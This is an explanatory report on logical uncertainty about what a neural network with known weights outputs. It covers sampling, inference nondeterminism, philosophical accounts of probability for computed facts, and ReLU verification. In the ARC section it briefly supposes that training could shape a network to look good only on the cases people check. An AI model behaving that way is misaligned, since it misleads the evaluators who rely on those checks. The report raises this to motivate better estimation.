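# Logical uncertainty about what a neural network with known weights will output

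## What remains unknown when every weight is known

A neural network is a mathematical function that multiplies and adds its input numbers in a fixed pattern to produce output numbers. The multipliers are its weights. The weights and the exact input together determine the output, but someone who has both still does not know the output until a person or machine has done the arithmetic.

Logical uncertainty means not knowing a fact that follows from what one already knows, because one has not yet done the calculation. For a small network and a single input, it lasts a fraction of a second. For a large network, or a question about all the inputs a network might receive, it can last indefinitely, and people still have to decide how much to trust the network in the meantime. To decide sensibly, they need to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has computed, which the usual theory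 of probability does not allow.

### The network as a function

The simplest common design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of weight matrices with a simple function between them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, write an MLP with $L$ hidden layers as

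$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi_L\!\left(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi_1\!\left(W^{(1)}x\right)\cdots\right).$$

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The first matrix $W^{(1)}$ turns the input into a set of weighted sums, the function $\phi_1$ acts on each sum separately, the next matrix forms weighted sums of the results, and so on up to the output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the functions $\phi$, the matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and most questions about the network would be easy to answer.

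A forward pass computes the network's output for one input. If each layer has $n$ units, each weight matrix requires about $n^2$ multiplications. A pass through an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 units therefore takes roughly 330,000 multiplications, which is easy for a computer but a lot to do by hand.

A much smaller network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

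$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Its first weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its second is the single row (1, −1). For questions about many inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of $z_2$ is also 1, because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Because $x_1$ feeds both hidden units, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.6.

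For the input (0.5, 1), $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and $y = 0.5 - 1.1 = -0.6$. For the input (−1, 0.5), the two sums are −1 and −0.2, so ReLU sets both to zero and $y = 0$. The three equations determine both outputs, but a reader who already had the equations probably did not know the outputs before reading this paragraph.

### Two ways of not knowing an output

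*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the distinction with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly what algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss the person didn't see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which the person has never worked out.

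The doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which calculation from present knowledge can't settle, so someone has to look. The doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, and thinking alone can reduce it. That paper came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A year earlier, the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) had described logical uncertainty in terms of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

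Both kinds of uncertainty occur in the small network. Someone who knows the weights and is told only that the inputs are Gaussian has empirical uncertainty about the next $y$, because it depends on draws not yet seen. Someone who also learns that the input is (0.5, 1) has no empirical uncertainty left, but still has to do the arithmetic to find $y$.

The same problem can arise in predicting the whole universe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a reasoner might know the true laws of physics and the universe's exact starting state, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows.

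The average of $y$ over Gaussian inputs is a single number, an integral fixed by the weights and the input distribution (the stated probabilities with which inputs are drawn). Doubt about its value is therefore logical. People most often confuse logical uncertainty with uncertainty about a random quantity when the unknown is an average like this one, because its definition mentions random inputs. Wu and colleagues also distinguish their work from much of deep learning theory, which averages over the choice of weights and so describes a typical network. Their algorithms receive the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output.

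### Estimating an average by running the network

The standard way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws $N$ random inputs from the input distribution, runs a forward pass on each, and averages the outputs.

How far off is the result likely to be? The usual measure is the mean squared error, the expected square of the gap between estimate and truth. The estimate is right on average, so its mean squared error is simply its variance. The variances of independent draws add, which gives the sum of $N$ outputs a variance of $N\,\text{Var}(y)$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides the variance by $N^2$. Hence

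$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{\text{Var}(y)}{N}.$$

In the small network, $\text{Var}(y)$ is about 0.32. With 100 runs, the mean squared error is about 0.0032, so the estimate is typically off by around 0.06. Reducing this typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs, or 10,000. Wu and colleagues use the same rule as the baseline for their own methods. In their baseline, sampling a network of width $n$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the computing time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

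The weights enter the error formula only through the variance. Someone could feed in inputs and record outputs without seeing the weights, and the estimate would be just as good. The weights provide much more information than this, which sampling does not use.

### Sorting the doubts about a deployed model

Real doubts about real systems are usually a mixture. Suppose a company wants to know how likely its language model is to produce a harmful reply to the next prompt. If the model's reply to each prompt $x$ is fixed, that probability is

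$$\sum_x P(x)\cdot[\text{the reply to } x \text{ is harmful}],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first factor is empirical, because it depends on what users will type. The second is logical. No one can simply fill in the brackets one at a time. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of only 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000.

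In practice, the weights and the prompt often don't determine a language model's reply. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks the next token. Many decoders pick at random using a pseudo-random number generator, which expands a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. Before anyone fixes the seed, the natural description of the reply is a probability distribution. Hydari and Iqbal observe that the reply is a deterministic function of the generator's state, the weights, the text the model receives, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. An unknown seed is therefore an unknown input, like an unknown prompt. Similarly, when the seed of a Monte Carlo sampling program is known, the estimate it is about to print is a logical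 fact.

A system that acts on the world, for example by searching the web or querying a database, also receives inputs that the random seed does not control.

| What someone does not know | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The next user's prompt | Empirical | Seeing the prompt |
| The seed | Empirical | Reading it from the server |
| What a live web page will return | Empirical | Requesting the page |
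| How the hardware ordered and rounded its sums | Empirical | Records of the run |
| The output for a stated input, seed and arithmetic | Logical | Doing the calculation |
| The average output over a stated input distribution | Logical | A long enough calculation |

The fourth row may be surprising, because runs with the same weights, prompt and decoder often produce different outputs. This happens even when the decoder involves no chance and always takes the highest-scoring token (called temperature 0).

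The problem comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates have almost equal scores, and all the later text then builds on that token.

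Sources disagree about why the order of additions changes from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for the forward pass of a language model, having repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. It attributes the change to batching instead. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another program for serving models.

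In one experiment, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

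If batching causes the differences between runs, the hardware adds no randomness. Each run is a definite calculation with a definite result, but the user does not know which calculation took place. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with no randomness in the decoder. For one reasoning model in a 16-bit number format, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that results still vary with the type of chip even when the order of addition is fixed for every batch size.

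Faults in the system that runs a model can also make its output uncertain, even when every weight is known. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug on one of Anthropic's hardware platforms affected requests to its model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Someone who had correctly calculated the model's outputs from its weights could still have been wrong about what users saw.

A question about a network's output is purely logical only if it specifies the arithmetic used. For example, the small network's output at (0.5, 1) is exactly −0.6, but a computer using ordinary double precision, which cannot represent 0.6 or 0.8 exactly, returns −0.6000000000000001. So $y$ is below −0.6 on the machine but not in exact arithmetic. Both results are mathematical facts, about two slightly different functions. From here on, this report uses exact arithmetic for the small network.

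### Why probability theory leaves no room for the doubt

Standard probability theory does not let us express the uncertainty that remains after the empirical uncertainty is gone. Someone who has not yet done the sum for (0.5, 1) cannot give 50% to "$y$ is negative", though that would be a natural way to describe their uncertainty.

Suppose we assign a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, to every sentence of a formal language that can describe computations. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines when these credences are coherent relative to a set of axioms. Coherence requires, among other things, that every theorem has credence 1 and that, if the axioms prove two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that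 if A provably implies B, the credence in B is at least the credence in A.

1. The weights and the input are finite strings of digits, and a forward pass is a finite list of multiplications, additions and comparisons. "This network, on this input, outputs −0.6" is therefore a claim about a computation that halts.
2. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves every true claim of that kind. The proof is the execution trace, the step-by-step record of the calculation. For the input (0.5, 1) it consists of the few lines of arithmetic given earlier.
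3. The true claim about the output is therefore a theorem, and its credence is 1.
4. Every rival claim, such as "the output is 0.8" or "the output is positive", contradicts a theorem, and its credence is 0.

The weights and the input together imply the output, so a coherent person who is certain of both is already certain of the output. This is logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes. The argument holds however long the computation is, and for a network with a trillion weights as well as one with six. Because a program can compute the average of $y$ to any number of decimal places, a coherent person must also assign probability 0 or 1 to a claim such as "the average lies between 0.1 and 0.2".

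Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the absurdity with a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

A coherent reasoner who knew a network's weights would assign credence 1 to the correct output for every input, and a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever evidence comes in. Such a reasoner would therefore learn nothing about the outputs from running the network, even in 10,000 Monte Carlo runs. Researchers run networks to find things out, so coherence cannot describe how they reason.

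Logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from what one already knows, might still be an ideal. *Inductive Coherence* treats it as the state of knowledge that a reasoner might reach after thinking forever. No computer program can reach that state for all sentences at once, because it would have to decide the behaviour of every possible computation. This limit doesn't apply to a single forward pass, which always finishes; the obstacle there is the amount of computation required. The ideal doesn't help someone who has to act before the calculation is done, because it amounts to believing the right answer, which they don't yet have.

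An obvious way to relax logical omniscience is to require certainty only about the theorems the reasoner has proved so far. Garrabrant and colleagues find versions of this rule in work by Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, and object that it leaves open which credences to hold before a proof is found. Someone could put 99% on "the output at (0.5, 1) is 5" until the forward pass was complete, then switch to the true output, without breaking the rule. Demski and Garrabrant add that in the computable version, which starts from some initial credences and conditions on each theorem as it is proved, the credences can swing back and forth instead of settling on reasonable values. Logical induction is one formal attempt to constrain the credences held before a proof.

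## What a probability for a fixed output can mean

Suppose the small network's output counts as "yes" when $y$ is greater than 1/3 and as "no" otherwise. Someone who has the weights but has not done the arithmetic assigns a 20% probability to a yes for the input (1.3, 0.2). Every run on that input gives the same answer, so the share of runs that come out yes is either 0% or 100%, and the 20% must measure something else. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for more than half a century about what it measures, and some of them hold that only 0 or 1 is a rational probability here.

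### The cost of thinking

Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory of probability as personal degree of belief, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

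Allowing for the cost of computation, even in a single case, already requires the kind of probability that the standard theory forbids. Suppose someone will win a dollar for correctly guessing whether the network outputs yes or no at (1.3, 0.2), and they assign 20% to yes. If they guess no, they expect to win 80 cents on average. Running the network first would guarantee the dollar, so the run is worth 20 cents to them, and if it costs more than that they should just guess. The 20-cent value depends on the 20% they assigned to yes.

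The statistician I. J. Good was willing to assign probabilities to questions whose answers are already determined. He called a probability dynamic if it can change through thinking alone, without any new observation. His example was chess, where the rules and the position settle whether White can force a win, yet a player's probability of a win reasonably rises and falls during the analysis. Good also recommended maximising expected benefit after accounting for the time and effort of thinking.

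Working out whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes thought, and so does working out whether to work that out. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, builds a model of fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and leaves this regress out on purpose. The model assumes that the analyst who compares ways of assigning probabilities can do whatever calculation the comparison needs. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves Savage's question for later.

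### The case for allowing only 0 and 1

The standard argument that credences should obey the probability axioms uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each acceptable at the bettor's own prices but together guarantee a loss. Someone who assigns 60% to yes and 60% to no will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the output is yes, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on no. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.20 to get $1 back and lose 20 cents whatever the network outputs.

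A similar argument seems to rule out the 20% as well. The network's hidden sums at (1.3, 0.2) are $z_1 = 1.3$ and $z_2 = 0.78 + 0.16 = 0.94$, so $y = 0.36$ and the output is yes. A bookmaker buys the yes ticket from our bettor for 20 cents and collects a dollar. The bettor is certain to lose 80 cents because the output is fixed by arithmetic. More generally, anyone with credence $p$ in a mathematical truth can be made to lose $1-p$ for certain, and anyone with credence $q$ in a mathematical falsehood can be made to lose $q$, so only credence 1 in the truth and 0 in the falsehood avoid a sure loss.

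The same problem arises if credences are judged by accuracy instead of betting losses. MacFie cites a theorem that, for ordinary uncertainty, a Dutch book exists exactly when some other set of credences would score better however things turn out. If the score is the squared difference between credence and truth, with truth counted as 1 and lower scores better, the 20% credence scores 0.64 in every logically possible world, while a credence of 1 scores 0.

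The bookmaker only had to look at the prices to exploit the person with 60% on both answers, but had to run the network to know whether to buy or sell the ticket of the person with 20% on yes. A bookmaker who had not run it could have sold the ticket instead of buying it and lost 80 cents. The second person's loss is therefore certain only to someone who has done the calculation that the bettor lacked the resources to do.

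This reply refutes the claim that every credence between 0 and 1 is irrational here. Some of the ordinary rules of probability still apply, because a bookmaker with no more computing power than the bettor can exploit a bettor who assigns 60% to each of the two answers. Garrabrant and colleagues use a restriction of this kind in logical induction, where a set of prices is tested only against trading strategies that a fast program can generate.

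MacFie's model contains a similar restriction. Let $f(x)$ be the price of a ticket on question $x$, $F(x)$ the amount it pays, and $g(x)$ the number of tickets that a trader buys, with a negative number for sales. Over all questions of length $n$, the trader gains

$$b_n(g) = \sum_x \big(F(x) - f(x)\big)\,g(x).$$

The prices fail if some trader within the computing limit never loses at any length and makes a profit at infinitely many lengths.

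A price-setter may lose to a trader even when both have the same kind of limit on running time. MacFie cites a result about SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Suppose the prices come from a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Then, unless P = NP (which would mean that such a program can solve SAT), some polynomial-time trader wins more than a fixed amount from it infinitely often. Although both run in polynomial time, the trader's running time can grow as a higher power than the price-setter's.

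Polynomial time is also far too generous a limit for a single network output, because a forward pass takes polynomial time and the trader can simply run the network. A limit under which 20% could be reasonable must be counted in finer units, such as multiplications. The small network needs only two nontrivial multiplications for this input, 0.6 × 1.3 and 0.8 × 0.2, so 20% is a reasonable probability only for someone who can't do both. For the network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the corresponding limit is anything well below 330,000 multiplications.

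A defender of 0 and 1 can drop the argument about the bookmaker and say that certainty is an ideal people miss because they are limited. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describes this as the most common response to the problem and argues that it is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". One reason to doubt the ideal is that a lucky guess can satisfy it. Someone who puts 100% on yes at (1.3, 0.2) because they like the sound of the word meets the ideal on this question, while someone who reasons carefully to 60% does not.

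### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

Suppose a network's weights and input determine that it will output yes. If assigning 20% probability to yes is still allowed, the other 80% has to go to no, which is mathematically impossible. It is then unclear what possibility the 80% describes.

Ian Hacking's answer, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, appeared alongside Savage's paper in 1967. Hacking pointed out that a person can know one statement, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second, because they have not put the two together. He therefore dropped the assumption that knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that people know everything they could deduce from what they know. A person's credences then depend on what is possible as far as that person knows. Someone who has the weights and the input but has not computed the output can treat both yes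 and no as possible and divide their credence between them.

Richard Pettigrew has since developed Hacking's idea into a fuller theory, which includes rules for learning logical facts and an account of when ignorance of logic is irrational. He still thinks that an agent with no limits on computing or storage should be logically omniscient. On his view, then, the 20% is acceptable because the agent who holds it has such limits.

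A theory like this risks permitting too much. To be useful, it has to allow uncertainty that comes from not having finished a long calculation, but not uncertainty that comes from missing a single obvious step. If the person with 60% on yes and 60% on no has never noticed that the two answers exclude each other, then as far as they know, both could be true. The bets that were supposed to expose their mistake then no longer guarantee a loss in every possibility they recognise. Dogramaci also argues against replacing logically possible worlds with ways a person thinks the world might be in order to lift the demand for certainty in logical truths.

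Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) makes that line depend on the reasoner's resources. Roughly, Gaifman works with a limited stock of sentences and requires credences to respect only the implications that the reasoner can derive within it. With a larger stock, the reasoner can derive more implications and may have to change those credences. For the network, the stock might include the sentence "yes and no exclude each other" but not the intermediate value 0.94. No single credence is then correct for everyone. Two people with different stocks can rationally disagree about the same output, and the mathematics doesn't determine which stock a person ought to have.

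In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Jaakko Hintikka defended the idea of impossible worlds that look possible to anyone who examines them only to a certain depth. His work on logic makes this idea precise with constituents, which *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) uses to assign probabilities to sentences. A constituent of depth $r$ is a finite description of a kind of world, stating how up to $r$ individuals in it are related. Constituents of the same depth exclude one another, and any sentence of that depth is equivalent to some set of them joined by "or". One can therefore assign a credence to each constituent and add up the credences of those in a sentence's set to get its probability.

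Some constituents describe impossible worlds, and no algorithm can identify them all at a given depth. But if an impossible constituent is expanded in enough detail, a mechanical check can find a contradiction in every extension of it. Until then, a reasoner can give it some credence without having overlooked a visible contradiction. Similarly, a world where the small network outputs no at (1.3, 0.2) looks consistent until someone computes $z_2 = 0.94$.

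This is hopeless as a practical method because each extra level of depth requires a number of descriptions equal to 2 raised to roughly the number at the level before. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic objection in a 2026 blog post. He considers a chess player who fails to see that a move allows an easy checkmate, and asks whether the player really had some credence in an impossible situation where the move was safe, and what that situation would be. Schwarz thinks that impossible worlds represent the problem superficially without explaining it. In his view, the player had all the information needed but had not put it into a form they could act on, so we need a model of how agents store and retrieve information.

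In *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent one state of mind by many credence functions, each of which guides the person in a particular kind of choice. Most people immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is an English word, but the same people can be stumped when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", because the information is available to them only for the first question. Elga and Rayo require obvious logical information to become available as a person's attention moves, so a person can combine information from different credence functions through a train of thought, and can weigh up what to attend to next.

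Fragmentation fits the forward pass rather well. The same person can answer 0.78 when asked for 0.6 × 1.3 and "20% yes" when asked for the network's output. But fragmentation doesn't explain why the probability should be 20% rather than 50%. Explaining that requires deciding what would make the probability a good one, and there are at least three serious candidates.

### A betting price under a computing limit

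The most direct reading is that 20% is a price. Given the computing available to them, the person would buy or sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the output is yes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains subjective probability this way in an account of its research on estimating networks' behaviour from their weights. ARC describes it as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, about either an empirical or a logical fact. Its examples are a 52% probability for an election result, 50% for the trillionth digit of π being even, and zero correlation between the two.

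MacFie also starts by defining probability in terms of betting, because that definition works as well for theorems as for the weather. It ties the number to decisions, which are the reason people want the number. The definition suits network outputs better than many mathematical claims, because a forward pass always finishes, so a bet on a single output can always be settled. Kurt Gödel, for example, once suggested that one could estimate the probability that, for every $n$, π has a non-zero digit between its $n$-th and $n^2$-th digits. There may be no proof or refutation of that statement, in which case a bet on it would never be settled.

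However, the price means little unless we state the gambler's computing limit. MacFie writes $p(\cdot \mid S)$ for a credence given computing resources $S$, by analogy with ordinary conditional probability, where the condition is a piece of information. A gambler who can do no multiplications and one who can do two will set different prices for the ticket at (1.3, 0.2), and both prices can be right.

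A bigger difficulty is that a price depends on who wants to trade. A stranger eager to buy the yes ticket for 20 cents may have run the network, so a sensible gambler will raise the price or refuse to deal. The gambler's opinion of the output then depends partly on their opinion of the stranger. We can infer the gambler's credence from the price only if we assume that the stranger knows no more than the gambler. That is an odd assumption, because anyone who offers a bet on arithmetic may have already worked out the answer.

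### A success rate over similar questions

MacFie thinks we should judge rules that assign a number to every question in a class, called plausibility functions, rather than answers to a single question. The best answer to a single question, such as "does this network output yes at (1.3, 0.2)?", is the truth, and a program can contain that answer without having worked it out. Given the probabilities with which questions arise, one plausibility function is better than another if its expected score is better, and the rational choice is the best function that fits within the computing limit.

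How well a rule does depends on how likely each question is to be asked. If we judged a rule by its worst case instead, it could do no better than answering 50% to everything, unless it could solve the problem exactly. For Gaussian inputs, the small network outputs yes about 20% of the time, so a rule that ignores the particular input can do no better than always answering 20%. On this reading, that is what the original 20% meant.

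Garrabrant and colleagues count it among the marks of good reasoning that, without better information, the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true. They trace this idea back to Savage. Someone who was nearly sure, for no reason, that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 9 would seem to be reasoning badly even if they turned out to be right.

The probability depends on which inputs count as similar to (1.3, 0.2). The network outputs yes for about 20% of all Gaussian inputs, about 40% of those whose first number is positive, and about 53% of those whose first number is greater than 1/3. This input belongs to all three classes, and also to the class that contains only itself, where the rate is 100%. MacFie accepts that the choice of class introduces a subjective element, and that people may disagree on the probability of a mathematical statement even if they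 agree on how to score it.

Gottlob Frege, whom MacFie quotes, had a deeper worry about treating mathematical statements as samples. He thought that mathematics lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Each number has its own properties, so checking a thousand cases is not like drawing a thousand times from an urn. Random sampling partly answers this worry for a network, because if the inputs are random draws from a stated distribution, the outputs are random draws too. This doesn't help with an input that somebody picked for a reason. For example, an attacker who searches for inputs that give a yes can find them however rare they are among random inputs.

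### The support of the arguments considered

The probability can also measure how strongly the arguments someone has considered support a yes. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, holds that reasoning according to plausible rules is what makes a credence rational, even a credence in a logical truth. On this view, someone who guessed 100% because they liked the word does not have a rational credence, though someone who reasoned to 60% might.

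For example, in the small network, the first hidden sum is 1.3, so the output is yes if the second is below about 0.97. Someone who has not yet looked at the second input number, and treats the second sum as an unrelated Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, gives yes a probability of 83%. Then they notice that the first input feeds both hidden units. This raises the expected second sum to 0.78 and lowers the probability of yes to 59%, although they have seen no new output. They were right to accept the better argument, even though it moved them further from the truth, since the output is yes.

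The 59% is also the success rate among Gaussian inputs whose first number is 1.3, and a fair price for a gambler who has to stop at that point. The readings often agree, but they differ on what to do with a batch of results. ARC gives an example from number theory. Each whole number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 pluses and 480 minuses. The sampling estimate of the average is $40/1000$, or 0.04.

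ARC's alternative starts by presuming that pluses and minuses are equally common and that one number's sign gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checked values then contribute only $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004, and the estimate for all the unchecked numbers stays at zero. Changing that estimate requires an argument that links the checked numbers to the others. ARC wants such estimates for neural networks because training may have shaped a network to look good on the cases that people check.

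ARC concedes that such an estimate can be terrible if its presumptions are false. It replies that some further argument would then reveal the problem, and that a better estimate could take that argument into account. This is more a hope than a result, and even if it is true, people may need the estimate before anyone has thought of the argument. It is also unclear how to weigh arguments against one another in general, although Gaussian arithmetic provides a way to do so for the small network. ARC says that reasonable people can disagree about how strongly two open conjectures bear on each other.

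### After someone runs the network

Now suppose that someone runs the network at (1.3, 0.2) and it outputs yes. Was 20% a mistake?

A probability can be the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the network produces a particular output. If the network does produce it, the seller owes a dollar, but they priced the ticket badly only if the same amount of computation could have produced a better price. Anyone who uses a probability this way has to state their computing limit and be willing to take either side of the bet against someone whose limit is no higher. Their prices for yes and no must add up to a dollar, because otherwise someone could exploit them without running the network. They must also give up the old price as soon as they can do more computation.

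If the 20% is a success rate, a single yes is little evidence against it. The user has to specify the class of questions and the rule for assigning probabilities in advance, then judge the rule by the count. Out of 1,000 random Gaussian inputs, around 200 should give a yes, and if 400 do, the rule is wrong. A success rate is easy to check, but it makes no special claim about (1.3, 0.2), so it is of little use to someone who cares about that one input, perhaps because an attacker chose it.

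If the 20% was a measure of support, whether it was reasonable depends on what the person had considered. It was a fine starting point for someone who had not yet looked at the input, but a poor summary for someone who had already worked out that the first hidden sum was 1.3 and knew how the second depended on it. Anyone who uses a probability this way has to be able to list their arguments and must change the number when somebody produces a good new one, even if no one has run the network. They can't raise it because the last ten inputs gave a yes unless they can explain how those inputs are relevant to this one.

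## Choosing the question: one output, an average or a guarantee

People ask three main types of question about a network whose weights they know: what it outputs for one input, how often it behaves a certain way over a distribution of inputs, and whether at least one input in a given set makes it behave that way. The weights determine all the answers, but some answers can take far more work to find than others.

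### Three questions about six weights

Computing the output for a single input takes one forward pass. For the small network at (2, 0), this means a few multiplications, which give hidden sums of 2 and 1.2 and an output of $y = 0.8$.

One question about an average is how often $y$ exceeds 1 when the inputs are Gaussian. This happens when $x_1 > 1$ and $x_2 < 0.5x_1 - 1.25$, so the answer is the probability that the input falls in a wedge-shaped region of the plane, about 5%. Each run checks only one point, so no number of runs gives that probability exactly, but an estimate from 10,000 runs would typically be off by only 0.2 percentage points.

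One example of a guarantee is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. We can prove this for all of these infinitely many inputs without running the network, because the network subtracts ReLU($z_2$), which is never negative, from ReLU($x_1$), which is at most 1 in this range.

Sampling is a poor substitute for such an argument. The slightly stronger claim that $y$ never exceeds 0.99 is false, because the output reaches exactly 1 at some points, such as (1, −0.75). But $y$ exceeds 0.99 at only about 1 in 1,500 points in the square, so a test of 1,000 random points would find no exception about half the time.

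### Two levels of probability

The 5% is a frequency over inputs. Like the average of $y$, it is a fixed number, and someone who has not calculated it can have a credence about it, such as 80% that it lies between 2% and 10%. The frequency depends on the weights and the input distribution, while the credence also depends on how much the person has calculated.

For a single random input, averaging merges the two levels into one probability. Someone who splits their credence evenly between a frequency of 2% and one of 8% should give a probability of 5% to the next input producing a $y$ above 1, the same as someone who is sure that the frequency is 5%.

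Over many inputs, it can be a serious mistake to merge the rate of harmful replies with uncertainty about that rate. Suppose one company is 99% sure that its model never gives a harmful reply, and assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that 1 reply in 100 is harmful. Another company is certain that its model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000. Both assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to harm in the next reply. Over a million replies, the first company faces a 1% chance of about 10,000 harmful replies and a 99% chance of none, while the second should expect about 100. The first company can reduce its uncertainty by testing or calculating, but the second already knows the rate and can lower it only by changing the model.

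A guarantee involves no frequency. It is true or false, and the only probability is someone's credence that it is true.

### Why guarantees are hard to check

Most networks don't come with an argument as neat as the one for the small network, so verification tools (programs that try to prove or refute guarantees) need a mechanical method. The basic one treats each ReLU as either active, when its sum is positive, or inactive, when it is not. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming quickly finds the largest possible output. The small network has four combinations:

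- If both ReLUs are inactive, $y = 0$.
- If only the second is active, $y = -z_2$, which is at most 0.
- If only the first is active, $y = x_1$, which is at most 1.
- If both are active, $y = 0.4x_1 - 0.8x_2$. The second is active only if $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 \geq 0$, so $-0.8x_2$ is at most $0.6x_1$, and $y$ is at most $x_1$, which is at most 1.

No combination allows $y$ to exceed 1, which proves the guarantee. With $n$ ReLUs, there are up to $2^n$ combinations. The network with four hidden layers of 256 units has 1,024 ReLUs, so it has up to about $10^{308}$ combinations. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a single linear program would be enough without the ReLUs.

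A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. This means that every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for SAT and every other problem with such certificates.

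Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For each clause, the network computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big),$$

where each $q$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum over all clauses, so it can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

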